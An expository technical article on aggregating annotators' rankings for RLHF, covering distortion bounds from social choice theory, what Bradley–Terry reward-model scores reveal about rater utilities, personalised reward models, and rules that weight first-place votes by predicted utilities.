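# Using a reward model's predicted utilities to aggregate annotator rankings

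## What do rankings leave out, and how is the loss measured?

Companies that develop language models use people's judgements of the models' outputs in further training. Usually, a person (a rater) ranks two or more outputs (responses) to the same prompt by preference. Raters disagree, so someone has to combine their rankings into one choice. A natural aim is to choose the response with the highest total utility, where a rater's utility for a response is a number expressing how much the response is worth to that rater.

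Rankings are ordinal information, which gives only the order of preferences, whereas cardinal information, such as utilities, also gives their strength. A reward model, which is trained on human comparisons to give each response a numerical score, could predict the missing utilities. These predictions may be wrong, so to tell whether they are worth using, we first need to know how well a choice can turn out with rankings alone. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, has worked this out for voters and candidates, and the results apply unchanged to raters and responses.

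*Optimal social choice functions* (Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2015) gives the usual reasons for asking raters for rankings rather than utilities. People find it hard to construct utilities and burdensome to state them precisely, but most can compare and order alternatives with little trouble.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to use comparisons to change a model's behaviour. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes its steps. Raters compare pairs of responses to many prompts; if they rank longer lists, developers often break the rankings into pairs. Developers then train a reward model to give each response a score. They assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers one response to another is a logistic function (an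 S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1) of the difference between the responses' scores. They adjust the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty that keeps it close to the model they started from. In the idealised optimum, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times an exponential function of its score. If the penalty is weak, a small difference in score can therefore change a response's probability greatly, and an error in combining raters' preferences that changes the scores only slightly can have a large effect on what the finished model writes.

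Normally, one reward model is used for everyone, and it gives each response a single score however much the raters disagreed. How that score relates to any one rater's utility is a separate question. Information is lost earlier, when preferences are recorded as rankings, even if every rater ranks every response without error.

### Two populations with the same rankings

Suppose 100 raters compare responses A and B, and 60 prefer A while 40 prefer B. Each rater has one unit of utility to divide between the two responses. Both populations below would produce these rankings.

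| Population | Each of the 60 who prefer A | Each of the 40 who prefer B | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lukewarm majority, intense minority | A 0.55, B 0.45 | A 0.10, B 0.90 | 37 | 63 |
| Intense majority, lukewarm minority | A 0.90, B 0.10 | A 0.45, B 0.55 | 72 | 28 |

B is the better response for the first population and A for the second. But the rankings split 60 to 40 in both populations, so they give no grounds for choosing differently. More raters would not help, since even a sample of a million would show the same split.

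*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, uses an even split between two outcomes to show how bad the mistake can be. Suppose A is chosen. The raters who prefer A may be almost indifferent, with utility of about 1/2 for each response, while the others have utility 1 for B and 0 for A. With n raters, A's total utility is then about n/4 and B's is about 3n/4, so choosing A yields a third of the utility that B would have. The possible loss is smaller when A has a larger majority. If a share p of raters prefers A, B's total in the same construction is (2 − p)/p times A's, or about 2.3 times at 60% and 1.2 times at 90%.

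Real raters are not perfectly consistent, and how often their choices vary partly reflects how strongly they feel. But Halpern and colleagues explain that the same win rates, pooled across raters, can fit populations with different total utilities unless choice probabilities increase linearly with utility differences.

### Welfare and distortion

Let n raters rank m responses, and write uᵢ(a) for rater i's utility for response a, which is never negative. Utilities are consistent with a ranking if no response stands above another that the rater values more; ties are allowed. The utilitarian welfare of a response is the sum of all raters' utilities for it:

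W(a) = u₁(a) + u₂(a) + … + uₙ(a)

A rule f takes the n rankings and returns a response. Its distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable welfare to the welfare of what the rule chooses:

distortion(f) = sup [ max over b of W(b) ] / W(f(rankings))

Here "sup" (supremum) means the largest value, or the limit that values approach, over every possible set of rankings and all utilities consistent with them. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always achieves the best possible welfare. A distortion of 3 means that it always achieves at least a third of the best possible welfare, and in the worst cases only a third or barely more. For a randomised rule, which gives each response a probability and then draws one, expected welfare replaces W(f(rankings)). Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced the measure in 2006. Because it makes no assumption about which utilities are likely, it can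 support a guarantee but can also look pessimistic.

### Why utilities need a common scale

Without further restrictions on utilities, every deterministic rule has unbounded distortion. Suppose a rule chooses A although one rater ranks B first. That rater might value A at zero and B at a million or a billion, and the ranking would be the same. More generally, Shah (2026) notes in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* that rescaling each person's utilities independently leaves all the rankings unchanged, so rankings cannot be used to put different people's utilities on one scale.

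Randomisation can cap the distortion at m, because a rule that ignores the rankings and draws one of the m responses uniformly at random picks the best one with probability 1/m. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022) observe in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* that no rule can improve on order m when utilities are unrestricted. In that setting, using the rankings therefore reduces distortion by at most a constant factor.

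The usual solution is the unit-sum assumption, under which each rater's utilities are non-negative and add up to 1 over the m responses. Boutilier and colleagues describe this as giving everyone an equal pool of "utility points". How unevenly a rater spreads the points reflects the intensity of their preferences. An indifferent rater gives 1/m to every response, while a rater who cares about only one response gives it the full 1. The proofs below rely mainly on two consequences of this assumption. A rater's favourite is worth at least 1/m, because the largest share cannot be smaller than the average. A response in k-th place is worth at most 1/k, because the k − 1 responses above it are each worth at least as much and the total is 1.

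*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) collects the reasons researchers give for assuming normalized utilities. Some concern fairness. Giving each person's utilities the same total resembles giving each person an equal vote, and it prevents anyone from gaining influence by inflating their numbers. Another reason is technical, since there is little hope of a reasonable guarantee when utilities are unbounded. Aziz concedes that this reason is somewhat self-serving.

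The older objection is to adding up different people's utilities at all. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that Kenneth Arrow held in 1951 that comparing utilities between people has "no meaning", and that John Harsanyi argued the contrary in 1955. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) distinguishes comparisons of level (is one person better off than another?), of unit (is one person's gain larger than another's?) and of zero (is a person's welfare positive or negative?). Finding the response with the highest total utility requires only comparisons of unit. Distortion is a ratio, so it also depends on where zero lies. Adding one to every rater's utility for every response would leave the best response unchanged but move every ratio towards 1.

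The unit-sum assumption stipulates both the unit and the zero of each rater's utility. According to *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026), people's utilities are comparable exactly when one can express them in a common unit. Under unit-sum, that unit is in effect a rater's total utility over the listed responses, which is a debatable choice for ranking model outputs. If the prompt is about drug interactions, a rater who takes the drugs and a rater who is just curious each get one unit to divide among the responses, though the first may have far more at stake. The unit also depends on the list. If somebody adds a response that one rater loves, that rater's utilities for all the others must shrink, and the rater loses influence over the choice among them. Boutilier and colleagues grant that comparability does not hold in every setting, but defend it as approximately right in many, such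 as recommender systems and electronic commerce.

Aziz offers a fallback for readers who reject comparing utilities between raters. If a choice secures a fraction α of the best welfare under unit-sum utilities, then no alternative could give every rater at least 1/α times as much utility and some rater strictly more than that. This holds however one rescales each rater's utilities, and it involves no comparison between raters. The guarantee is weak, though, because any response that one rater ranks first and values above zero satisfies it, since no alternative could give that rater more.

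Unit-range utilities instead make each rater's favourite worth exactly 1, whatever the rest add up to. Metric distortion treats raters and candidates as points in one space and defines a candidate's disutility to a rater as the distance between them, which puts all raters on the same scale without normalisation. The bounds are far lower than for unit-sum utilities. The best distortion a deterministic rule can achieve is 3, and Shah proves that a randomised rule achieves 2.1441. These figures hold only if preferences have that geometry, so they do not replace the unit-sum bounds.

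### What rankings alone guarantee

The simplest sensible rule is plurality, which chooses the response with the highest plurality score, meaning the number of raters who rank it first. Under unit-sum utilities its distortion is at most m², and Anshelevich and colleagues give a two-line proof:

1. The n first places fall on m responses, so the winner has at least n/m of them, each worth at least 1/m, and its welfare is at least n/m².
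2. No response can have welfare above n, so the ratio is at most m².

That comes to 100 for ten responses and 10,000 for a hundred. *Subset Selection Via Implicit Utilitarian Voting* (Caragiannis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) tightens the bound to 1 + m(m − 1), or 91 and 9,901. It also gives an exact formula for the worst case on any particular set of rankings. The formula compares the chosen response a with each other response b. For every rater who places b above a, it takes 1 divided by the position that rater gives b. It adds these values up, multiplies the sum by m, divides by a's plurality score and adds 1. The result is how much better b might be than a, and the distortion is the largest result over all b.

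The formula gives a sharper bound for plurality. Each rater who put b first contributes 1 to the sum, each rater who put a first contributes 0, and everyone else contributes at most 1/2. Because a won, at least as many raters put a first as put b first, so the sum is at most n/2. The distortion is therefore at most 1 + m²/2, which is 51 for ten responses and 5,001 for a hundred.

No deterministic rule can guarantee much lower distortion than plurality. *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Kalantzis and Voudouris, 2025) gives a clear example. Suppose there are ten responses and 900 raters. Nine of the responses are each the favourite of 100 raters, and the tenth is everybody's second choice. If a rule chooses the tenth, its distortion can be infinite, because each rater may value only their favourite, which leaves the tenth with zero welfare. The rule therefore has to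 choose one of the nine. The 100 supporters of that response may value all ten responses equally, which gives it a welfare of 100 × 1/10 = 10. The other 800 raters may value their favourite and the tenth response at 1/2 each, which gives the tenth a welfare of 10 + 400 = 410. The distortion is then 41. With m responses, the same construction gives 1 + m(m − 2)/2, or 4,901 for a hundred responses. The best distortion that any deterministic rule can guarantee is of order m².

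These numbers are large partly because they are ratios, and the chosen response may be worth almost nothing. Caragiannis and colleagues also study regret, the largest possible shortfall in welfare per rater. In the example it is (410 − 10)/900, or about 0.44. Plurality's regret never exceeds 1/2, however many responses there are, and no deterministic rule can guarantee less. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, who study how predictions can supplement rankings, measure their results by distortion, so comparisons with those results have to use distortion too.

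Randomised rules have far lower distortion. A language model already draws its responses from a probability distribution, so a lottery over responses is less unusual here than in an election. In a small example from Ebadian and colleagues, three raters rank three responses a > b > c, b > a > c and a > c > b. By the formula above, choosing a has a distortion of 2.5, choosing b has a distortion of 7, and choosing c, which nobody ranks first, has unbounded distortion. A lottery that picks a with probability of about 0.59 and b otherwise lowers the distortion to about 1.5, because utilities that make one of the two look worthless make the other look good.

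Boutilier and colleagues show that no lottery can avoid worst-case distortion on the order of √m. They split the n raters into √m equal groups, each with a different favourite. Any lottery must give at least one of these favourites a probability of 1/√m or less. Suppose that favourite's supporters value it at 1 and everyone else is indifferent. Its welfare is then at least n/√m, while the lottery's expected welfare is at most about 3n/m, so the distortion is at least √m/3. Ebadian and colleagues note that a closer reading of the argument raises this bound to √m/2.

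They also found the first rule to match this rate. Half the time, the rule draws a response uniformly at random. The other half, it draws a committee of √m responses and picks a member uniformly. The committee comes from a stable lottery, a distribution over committees under which, for any response b, the expected number of raters who prefer b to every member is below n/√m. Such a distribution always exists. Let b be the best response. Raters who like some committee member at least as much as b get at least as much total utility from the committee as from b, and the rest get at most 1 less each. The members' combined welfare is therefore at least W(b) − n/√m in expectation, and a random member's is at least W(b)/√m − n/m. The uniform draw has an expected welfare of exactly n/m, which cancels the −n/m when the two halves are averaged. The rule's expected welfare is therefore at least W(b)/(2√m),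 so its distortion is at most 2√m. The same bound holds for unit-range utilities.

| Guarantee from exact rankings, unit-sum utilities | Formula | m = 10 | m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, two-line proof | at most m² | 100 | 10,000 |
| Plurality, sharper count | at most 1 + m²/2 | 51 | 5,001 |
| Any deterministic rule | at least 1 + m(m − 2)/2 | 41 | 4,901 |
| Stable lottery rule | at most 2√m | 6.3 | 20 |
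| Any randomised rule | at least √m/2 | 1.6 | 5 |

Distortion can depend less on the number of responses, m, when the utilities have more structure. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) represents raters and responses as vectors of d features and adapts the stable lottery rule to achieve a distortion of order √d, regardless of m.

All of these figures describe the worst case, and typical losses can be much smaller. Boutilier and colleagues tested rules that award points by position in each ranking. On simulated utilities and one real data set, they found very low distortion on average. One of these rules, the Borda count, gives a response one point for every response ranked below it. Its worst-case distortion is unbounded because it can elect a response that no rater ranks first.

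## What does a reward model's score say about a rater's utility?

Developers fit a reward model to comparisons. If we use its scores in place of the missing utilities, any information they contain about how strongly people feel must therefore come from the assumptions behind the fit, mainly the Bradley–Terry model.

### What the Bradley–Terry loss fixes

Write r(y) for the score of response y, and suppose that in each comparison a rater prefers y⁺ to y⁻. Developers choose the scores that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss:

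L(r) = sum over all comparisons of log(1 + exp(−[r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)]))

Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. It is about 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.31 if the preferred response scores one point higher, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

The loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of zero has no particular meaning. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) note in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that the best-fitting scores are unique only up to such a shift. Kang (2026) shows in *Personalized Alignment Revisited* that the shift can differ between prompts and between people without affecting which response ranks highest.

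Differences do have a unit, which comes from the noise in people's choices. A one-point lead means odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring response. To relate this to utility, suppose that rater i prefers a to b with probability

σ(β[uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(b)])

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function and β, the inverse temperature, measures how reliably choices follow utilities. A reward model that fitted this one rater perfectly would have r(a) equal to βuᵢ(a) plus a constant. The unit-sum assumption settles the constant but not β. If r̄ is the rater's average score over the m responses, then

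uᵢ(a) = 1/m + (r(a) − r̄)/β

Take three responses with scores of 2, 1 and 0. If β is 3, the utilities are 0.67, 0.33 and 0. If β is 6, they are 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, and if β is 30, they are 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. All three cases give the same choice probabilities, so no number of comparisons can distinguish a rater who cares a lot but chooses carelessly from one who is nearly indifferent but chooses with great care.

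### Disagreeing raters and the Borda score

So far there has been only one rater. When raters disagree, the fit has to reconcile them, and it does so by a voting rule. The Borda score of a response is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a random rival. (This is the Borda count, rescaled.) Suppose that developers have unlimited comparisons, draw both responses in each pair independently from the same pool, and can give every response any score they like. Then the fitted scores put the responses in order of their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues trace the result back to the work of Ernst Zermelo, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, restate it for reward models. The proof is short:

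1. Let P(y ≻ z) be the share of raters who prefer y to z. If r(y) rises slightly, the expected loss changes at a rate proportional to the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z) over rivals z.
2. At the minimum this rate is zero. The average win rate that the model predicts for y therefore equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda score.
3. The predicted average win rate is an increasing function of r(y), and the function is the same for every response. A response with a higher Borda score therefore has a higher fitted score.

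A Borda score measures how widely people accept a response rather than how much they value it. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, if raters always choose the response they value more, the Borda score is the response's average percentile across raters, where its percentile for each rater is the share of responses that the rater values less. A rater's favourite gets about the same percentile whether the rater values it slightly more than the runner-up or vastly more.

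The Borda score also depends on which other responses are being compared. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, so A scores higher. Now add a clumsy paraphrase of B, which everyone ranks just below B. A beats both B and the paraphrase 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and the paraphrase every time, for an average of 70%, so B now scores higher than A even though no rater has changed their opinion of either. Language models often produce near-duplicates, and Halpern and colleagues describe a weighted version of the loss in which large groups of similar responses count for less.

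### Equal win rates, different welfare

Noisy choices give some clue to how strongly each rater feels, but pooling choices across raters can hide it. In the example below, every rater has a β of 10 and one unit of utility to divide between A and B.

| Population of 100 raters | Utilities | How often each rater chooses A | Overall win rate of A | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
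| United | All 100: A 0.52, B 0.48 | 60% | 60% | 52 | 48 |
| Divided | 70 raters: A 0.59, B 0.41 | 86% | 60% | 41 | 59 |
| | 30 raters: A 0, B 1 | Almost never | | | |

A reward model fitted to either population scores A about 0.41 points above B. Dividing this gap by β gives A an average utility 0.04 units higher than B's. That is correct for the united population, but in the divided one, B's average utility is about 0.17 units higher than A's.

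The cause is the shape of the logistic curve. The 30 raters who favour B feel more than five times as strongly as the 70 who favour A, but each moves the win rate only about 1.4 times as far from an even split. The probability of a choice can't exceed 100%, so a strong preference barely affects the win rate more than a moderate one does. Gölz and colleagues point out the problem would disappear if raters voted for a single response with probability equal to their utility for it, because the vote totals would then estimate total utility directly.

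Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method, even with unlimited pooled comparisons, will put responses in the wrong order of average utility for some population. They give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the reward model learns to give that information lower scores. This slightly helps the majority but badly hurts the students who need the grant.

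In a more hopeful result from the same work, the fitted scores put the responses in the right order if raters' deviations from the average utility are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for every response, with no odd gaps. These assumptions seem plausible for careless errors, but much less so for a response that one group needs and everyone else finds mildly annoying.

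### When the reward model misorders a pair that everyone agrees on

The Borda result assumes that each response can have any score. A real reward model has to score responses it has never seen, so it computes all its scores from shared parameters, and improving one score can worsen another. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case, in which a response's score is a weighted sum of its features. They prove that the best-fitting weights can rank one response above another even when every rater prefers the other. This mistake differs in kind from those above because the comparisons contain enough information to avoid it, since a response that every rater prefers has higher welfare whatever their utilities are.

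Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give an example with a single rater, shown here with convenient numbers. Three responses have two features each: a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.01, 0.01). The rater's utility is 0.1 times the first feature plus the second, so the rater prefers a to c and c to b. Response a differs from both b and c by about one unit in the first feature, while b and c hardly differ at all. If the overall size of the model's weights is limited, the loss therefore falls most when the model puts nearly all its weight on the first feature. The model then scores c at about −0.01 and b at 0, which reverses the rater's preference between them.

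With several raters, disagreement keeps the weights small without an imposed limit. If some prefer a to b and others b to a, a large score difference in either direction incurs a heavy loss on the comparisons from raters who prefer the lower-scored response. Ge and colleagues use this in their proof. They start with three responses that a majority ranks in one order and everyone else ranks in reverse, then add a near-copy of each. All the raters prefer one of the copies to its original, but the weights that best fit the conflicting rankings give that copy a lower score than its original.

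A more flexible model doesn't necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy show that the failure persists for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width if the weights are suitably bounded. They also show that linear scores agree with unanimous raters in an idealised setting where the differences between compared pairs are all the same size and spread evenly across all directions. So developers may be able to reduce the problem by choosing which pairs to compare.

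*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) measures how often a fitted reward reverses the order that raters prefer, using real rankings. The data come from an experiment in which each member of a five-person group ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. A linear Bradley–Terry fit reversed 2.24% of the pairs on which all five agreed, and 22.71% of the pairs on which only a majority did. The paper's own method, which penalises such reversals directly, cut these figures to 0.44% and 1.72%. Only the unanimous reversals are certain to be errors about welfare, since a minority may feel strongly enough to outweigh a majority. Unanimous reversals are rare here, and in the constructed examples they involve nearly identical responses, so they may do little harm, but they show that a fitted score can contradict the data.

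### One score for everyone or one for each rater

The scores discussed so far are pooled predictions, which give each response one number for all raters. A per-rater prediction gives each rater's utility for each response. In the divided population above, it could show that 30 people find A worthless, which no pooled score can show.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose something in between, a model that predicts a spread of scores for each response. They tested it on data in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of data scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of test prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. One trained only on the harmlessness comparisons did so for 4%. Training on both but judging responses by the low end of their predicted spread reduced the rate from 25% to 13% in the best case. The spread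 shows that raters disagree about a response, but not which raters favor it.

Personalised reward models try to predict each person's preferences. Since one person supplies few comparisons, these models borrow from everyone else's. *LoRe* (2025) does this by learning a few basic reward functions that all raters share and a set of weights for each rater:

rᵢ(y) = wᵢ₁φ₁(y) + wᵢ₂φ₂(y) + … + wᵢₖφₖ(y)

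A new rater then needs only enough comparisons to estimate k weights. Other models use the same parameters for every rater and take a description of the rater, or some of their past choices, as extra input.

Kang works out when shared functions can be learned at the best possible rate. Roughly, the raters' weights must together cover every feature that could change which response is best for somebody. If no rater in the data cares about humour, their comparisons give no information about how to score it.

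*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares its own personalised method and several earlier ones with a pooled Bradley–Terry fit, using PRISM, a data set of conversations rated by people from many countries, and a set of judgements of summaries of Reddit posts. Most of the personalised methods barely improved on the pooled fit, and some did worse. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part. Removing the personal part changed accuracy on Community Alignment, another multi-country data set, by 0.07 percentage points, well within the noise. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains pairs of generally good responses in which one meets a particular user's stated needs and the other deliberately ignores them.

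| Test of which response a person prefers | Pooled fit | Best personalised model |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM (Cai and colleagues) | 64.4% | 65.3% |
| Reddit summaries, 100 comparisons per rater (Cai and colleagues) | 67.8% | 69.6% |
| Community Alignment (Eldagla and colleagues) | 67% | 67% |
| Arts questions (Ma and colleagues) | 59.3% | 60.0% |
| Lifestyle questions (Ma and colleagues) | 57.5% | 67.3% |
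| Society questions (Ma and colleagues) | 60.9% | 67.6% |

Ma and colleagues found the highest accuracy, 75.94%, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had no information about the user. They attribute this to overlap between what a particular user wants and what people want in general. Their human evaluators also rated the rejected responses somewhat less helpful, so general quality probably explains part of the result.

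The null result of Eldagla and colleagues is informative because they checked that their method could detect personal differences. When they created artificial raters with strongly opposed tastes, a rater's own predicted preferences were 40 percentage points more accurate than another rater's. On the real data, the advantage was about zero. Weaker differences, or ones that the model's features don't capture, could still exist. They also report that, according to its authors, *LoRe*'s published accuracies were affected by a bug in data preparation, so some earlier evidence for personalisation was too favourable.

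More elaborate models do a little better. In *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a description of the user and a scoring guide before it judges the responses. This beat earlier personalised models by 2.31% on average, and sampling several scoring guides and using the preferences of similar users added about 3%.

Averages can also hide people for whom the models are often wrong. For the tenth of PRISM users with the lowest accuracy, the method of Cai and colleagues was right only about 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Some of that is chance, because each user has only a few conversations to test on and this group was picked for its low accuracy.

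All of these figures measure how often a model correctly predicts which of two responses a person prefers. We already know this for raters who have ranked the responses. We need the model to estimate the gaps in utility between responses, which accuracy on pairs doesn't measure. A model that scored three responses 2, 1 and 0 would have the same accuracy as one that scored them 200, 1 and 0. It would be more useful to know whether people choose the higher-scoring response as often as the score difference implies, though even a perfectly calibrated model would leave β unknown.

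### Turning scores into utilities that sum to 1

Suppose we want to use per-rater scores anyway. They need to match each rater's ranking and satisfy the unit-sum assumption, which takes three steps:

1. Obtain the rater's score for each of the m responses from a personalised reward model.
2. Fit the scores to the order the rater reported, using isotonic regression. This finds the numbers closest to the scores, by squared error, that never rise as one goes down the ranking. In practice, one averages neighbouring responses whose scores are the wrong way round until none are left. If a rater ranks A, B, C, D and their scores are 1.5, 2.5, 1 and 0, the result is 2, 2, 1 and 0.
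3. Rescale the results to sum to 1. Linear rescaling subtracts the lowest number from all of them and divides by the new total, which here gives 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. If all the numbers are equal, each response gets 1/m.

Isotonic regression removes any contradiction with the ranking, including reversals of unanimous pairs. The gaps still depend on the model, and on how one rescales. A common alternative to linear rescaling is softmax, which makes each utility proportional to the exponential of the score. If we somehow knew β, we could instead use the formula given earlier. The three methods disagree even in simple cases:

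| Scores | Linear rescaling | Softmax | Formula with β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 |
| 0.02, 0.01, 0 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 |

Doubling the scores has no effect under linear rescaling. This is an advantage if the scores doubled only because the rater chose more consistently, but it also means that a rater who is almost indifferent gets the same utilities as one who cares a great deal. Softmax values do change when the scores double, but using them as utilities treats the whole change as a change in utility. Under the natural extension of the Bradley–Terry model to longer lists, softmax computes the probability that the rater would pick each response from the whole list. These probabilities equal the rater's utilities only if people choose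 in proportion to their utilities.

The choice of normalization method can change which response wins. Suppose one rater's scores for A, B and C are 2, 1.2 and 0, and another's are 0, 1.2 and 2. Linear rescaling gives the compromise response B a total of 0.75 and the other two about 0.63 each. Softmax gives B 0.57 and the others 0.72 each.

If all raters had the same β, we could find the best response without knowing β. Changing β in the formula stretches or shrinks everyone's utilities around 1/m by the same factor, so the order of the totals stays the same. This is probably the strongest argument for using scores as cardinal predictions, but it holds only if the per-rater scores are accurate and the raters are equally careful. If some raters choose more consistently than others who feel just as strongly, the more consistent raters' preferences will count for more.

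Using pooled scores instead of per-rater scores creates a worse problem. For raters who agree with the pooled order, the conversion keeps the predicted gaps. For raters whose order is the exact reverse, isotonic regression averages all the scores together, so they appear indifferent. In the divided population, about 60 of the 100 raters would rank A first in a single comparison. Linear rescaling would give each of them utilities of 1 for A and 0 for B, and each of the other 40 a utility of 0.5 for both. The predicted totals would be 80 for A and 20 for B, while the true totals are 41 and 59.

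## How can rankings and predicted utilities be combined into one choice?

Suppose every rater has ranked the responses and a reward model has predicted each rater's utility for each response. Suppose also that each rater's predicted utilities agree with their ranking and sum to 1, as they do after the conversion described above. The obvious next step is to add up each response's predicted utilities across raters and choose the response with the highest total.

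Choosing the response with the highest predicted total utility finds the best response if the predictions are exactly right. If they are wrong, it may choose a response that no rater ranks first and that may be worth nothing to anybody. Plurality avoids this risk by ignoring the predictions, but this means it can't benefit from good ones.

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues look for rules between these two extremes using learning-augmented algorithms, a framework in which an algorithm receives a prediction of unknown quality. The algorithm should do well if the prediction is right and avoid very bad results if it is wrong. *Optimal Metric Distortion with Predictions* (Berger, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply the framework to metric distortion. By their count, more than 140 papers from the preceding five years use it for other problems, such as scheduling.

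The framework uses two numbers to evaluate a rule. Here u are the raters' true utilities, û are the predicted ones, and f(rankings, û) is the response the rule chooses.

- **Consistency** is the largest possible value of [max over b of W(b)] / W(f(rankings, û)) when û = u, so that the prediction is exactly right.
- **Robustness** is the largest possible value of the same ratio over every û, however wrong.

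Consistency and robustness are both distortions, so lower is better, and a rule with a robustness of 1,000 is less robust than one with a robustness of 100. For a rule that ignores predictions, both are equal to its ordinary distortion. Choosing the option with the highest total predicted utility has a consistency of 1 and unbounded robustness. Real predictions fall between perfect and arbitrary, and a rule's guarantee for them depends on the size of the error.

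### Why a guess at the best response isn't enough

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues show that predicting only the best response, though easier than predicting every rater's utilities, doesn't help a deterministic rule. If the rule's robustness is bounded, its consistency is still of order m², the same order that plurality guarantees without any prediction.

The earlier example with ten responses and 900 raters shows why. Nine of the responses are each the favourite of 100 raters, and the tenth is everybody's second choice. Suppose the tenth is predicted to be best. A rule with bounded robustness still cannot choose it, because it may have zero welfare. The rule must choose one of the other nine, and the prediction does not distinguish between them. As before, the chosen response may have a welfare of only 10 while the tenth has 410, so the distortion is 41 even though the prediction was right.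 For any number of responses, the lower bound is the same as for rules that use rankings alone.

A full set of predicted utilities would help the rule choose among the nine, because it would show which of them have indifferent supporters. But it would not make the tenth response a safe choice. Suppose the rankings are the same and every rater's predicted utility is 1/2 for their favourite and 1/2 for the tenth response. The tenth response then has a predicted welfare of 450, and each of the others has 50. A rule with bounded robustness still has to choose one of the nine, so if the predictions are right, its distortion is 9. With m responses, the same argument shows that no deterministic rule with bounded robustness can have a consistency below m − 1.

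This barrier exists only because a response that everybody ranks second could be worth nothing to anybody. That seems unlikely for ten fluent answers to the same question. If we assumed that a rater's second choice is always worth at least, say, a tenth of their first, the tenth response would be a safe choice in this example. The unit-sum assumption sets no such minimum, so the guarantees below have to allow for the worst case. They also cover only deterministic rules, since a lottery could give the tenth response some probability without always choosing it.

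### Weighting each first place by its predicted utility

Since a response without first places is never safe, it makes sense to look at what responses are worth to the raters who rank them first. The first-place welfare of a response is its total utility to those raters:

F(a) = sum of uᵢ(a) over the raters i who rank a first

Let F̂(a) be the same sum with predicted utilities. The simplest rule that Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues propose, which we call the first-place rule, chooses the response with the highest F̂. It works like plurality, except that each rater's vote for their favourite response is weighted by the reward model's predicted utility of that response for that rater, which is between 1/m and 1.

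Here is an example with 100 raters and three responses. The predictions are accurate.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to each of 60 raters, who rank A, B, C | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Utility to each of 40 raters, who rank B, C, A | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| First places | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| First-place welfare | 24 | 36 | 0 |
| Total welfare | 24 | 57 | 19 |

Plurality chooses A, which has a welfare of 24. The first-place rule chooses B, which has a welfare of 57 and is the best response. The 60 raters who prefer A do so only slightly, while the 40 who prefer B do so strongly.

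The first-place rule has a consistency of at most m:

1. No response is worth more to a rater than the rater's favourite. The welfare of any response b is therefore at most the sum of all raters' utilities for their favourites, which equals the sum of F over the m responses.
2. The largest of m numbers is at least 1/m of their sum, so the largest F is at least W(b)/m.
3. If the predictions are right, the rule chooses the response with the largest F, and the welfare of that response is at least its F.

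Its robustness is at most m³ or nm, whichever is smaller:

1. Every rater's predicted utility for their favourite is at least 1/m. The values of F̂ therefore add up to at least n/m, and the largest is at least n/m².
2. No predicted utility exceeds 1, so a response with an F̂ of n/m² or more has at least n/m² first places. It also has at least one.
3. Whatever the true utilities are, each rater who ranks the response first values it at 1/m or more. Its true welfare is therefore at least n/m³ and at least 1/m. No response can have welfare above n, so the distortion is at most m³ and at most nm.

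The robustness proof uses the predictions only in its first two steps, which require them to agree with the rankings and sum to 1. If we used raw scores, a single rater with a score of 1,000 could outweigh everyone else. The nm bound would still hold if at least one rater ranked the winner first, but the m³ bound would not. The rule's robustness therefore depends partly on converting scores to utilities, although nobody knows which conversion is correct.

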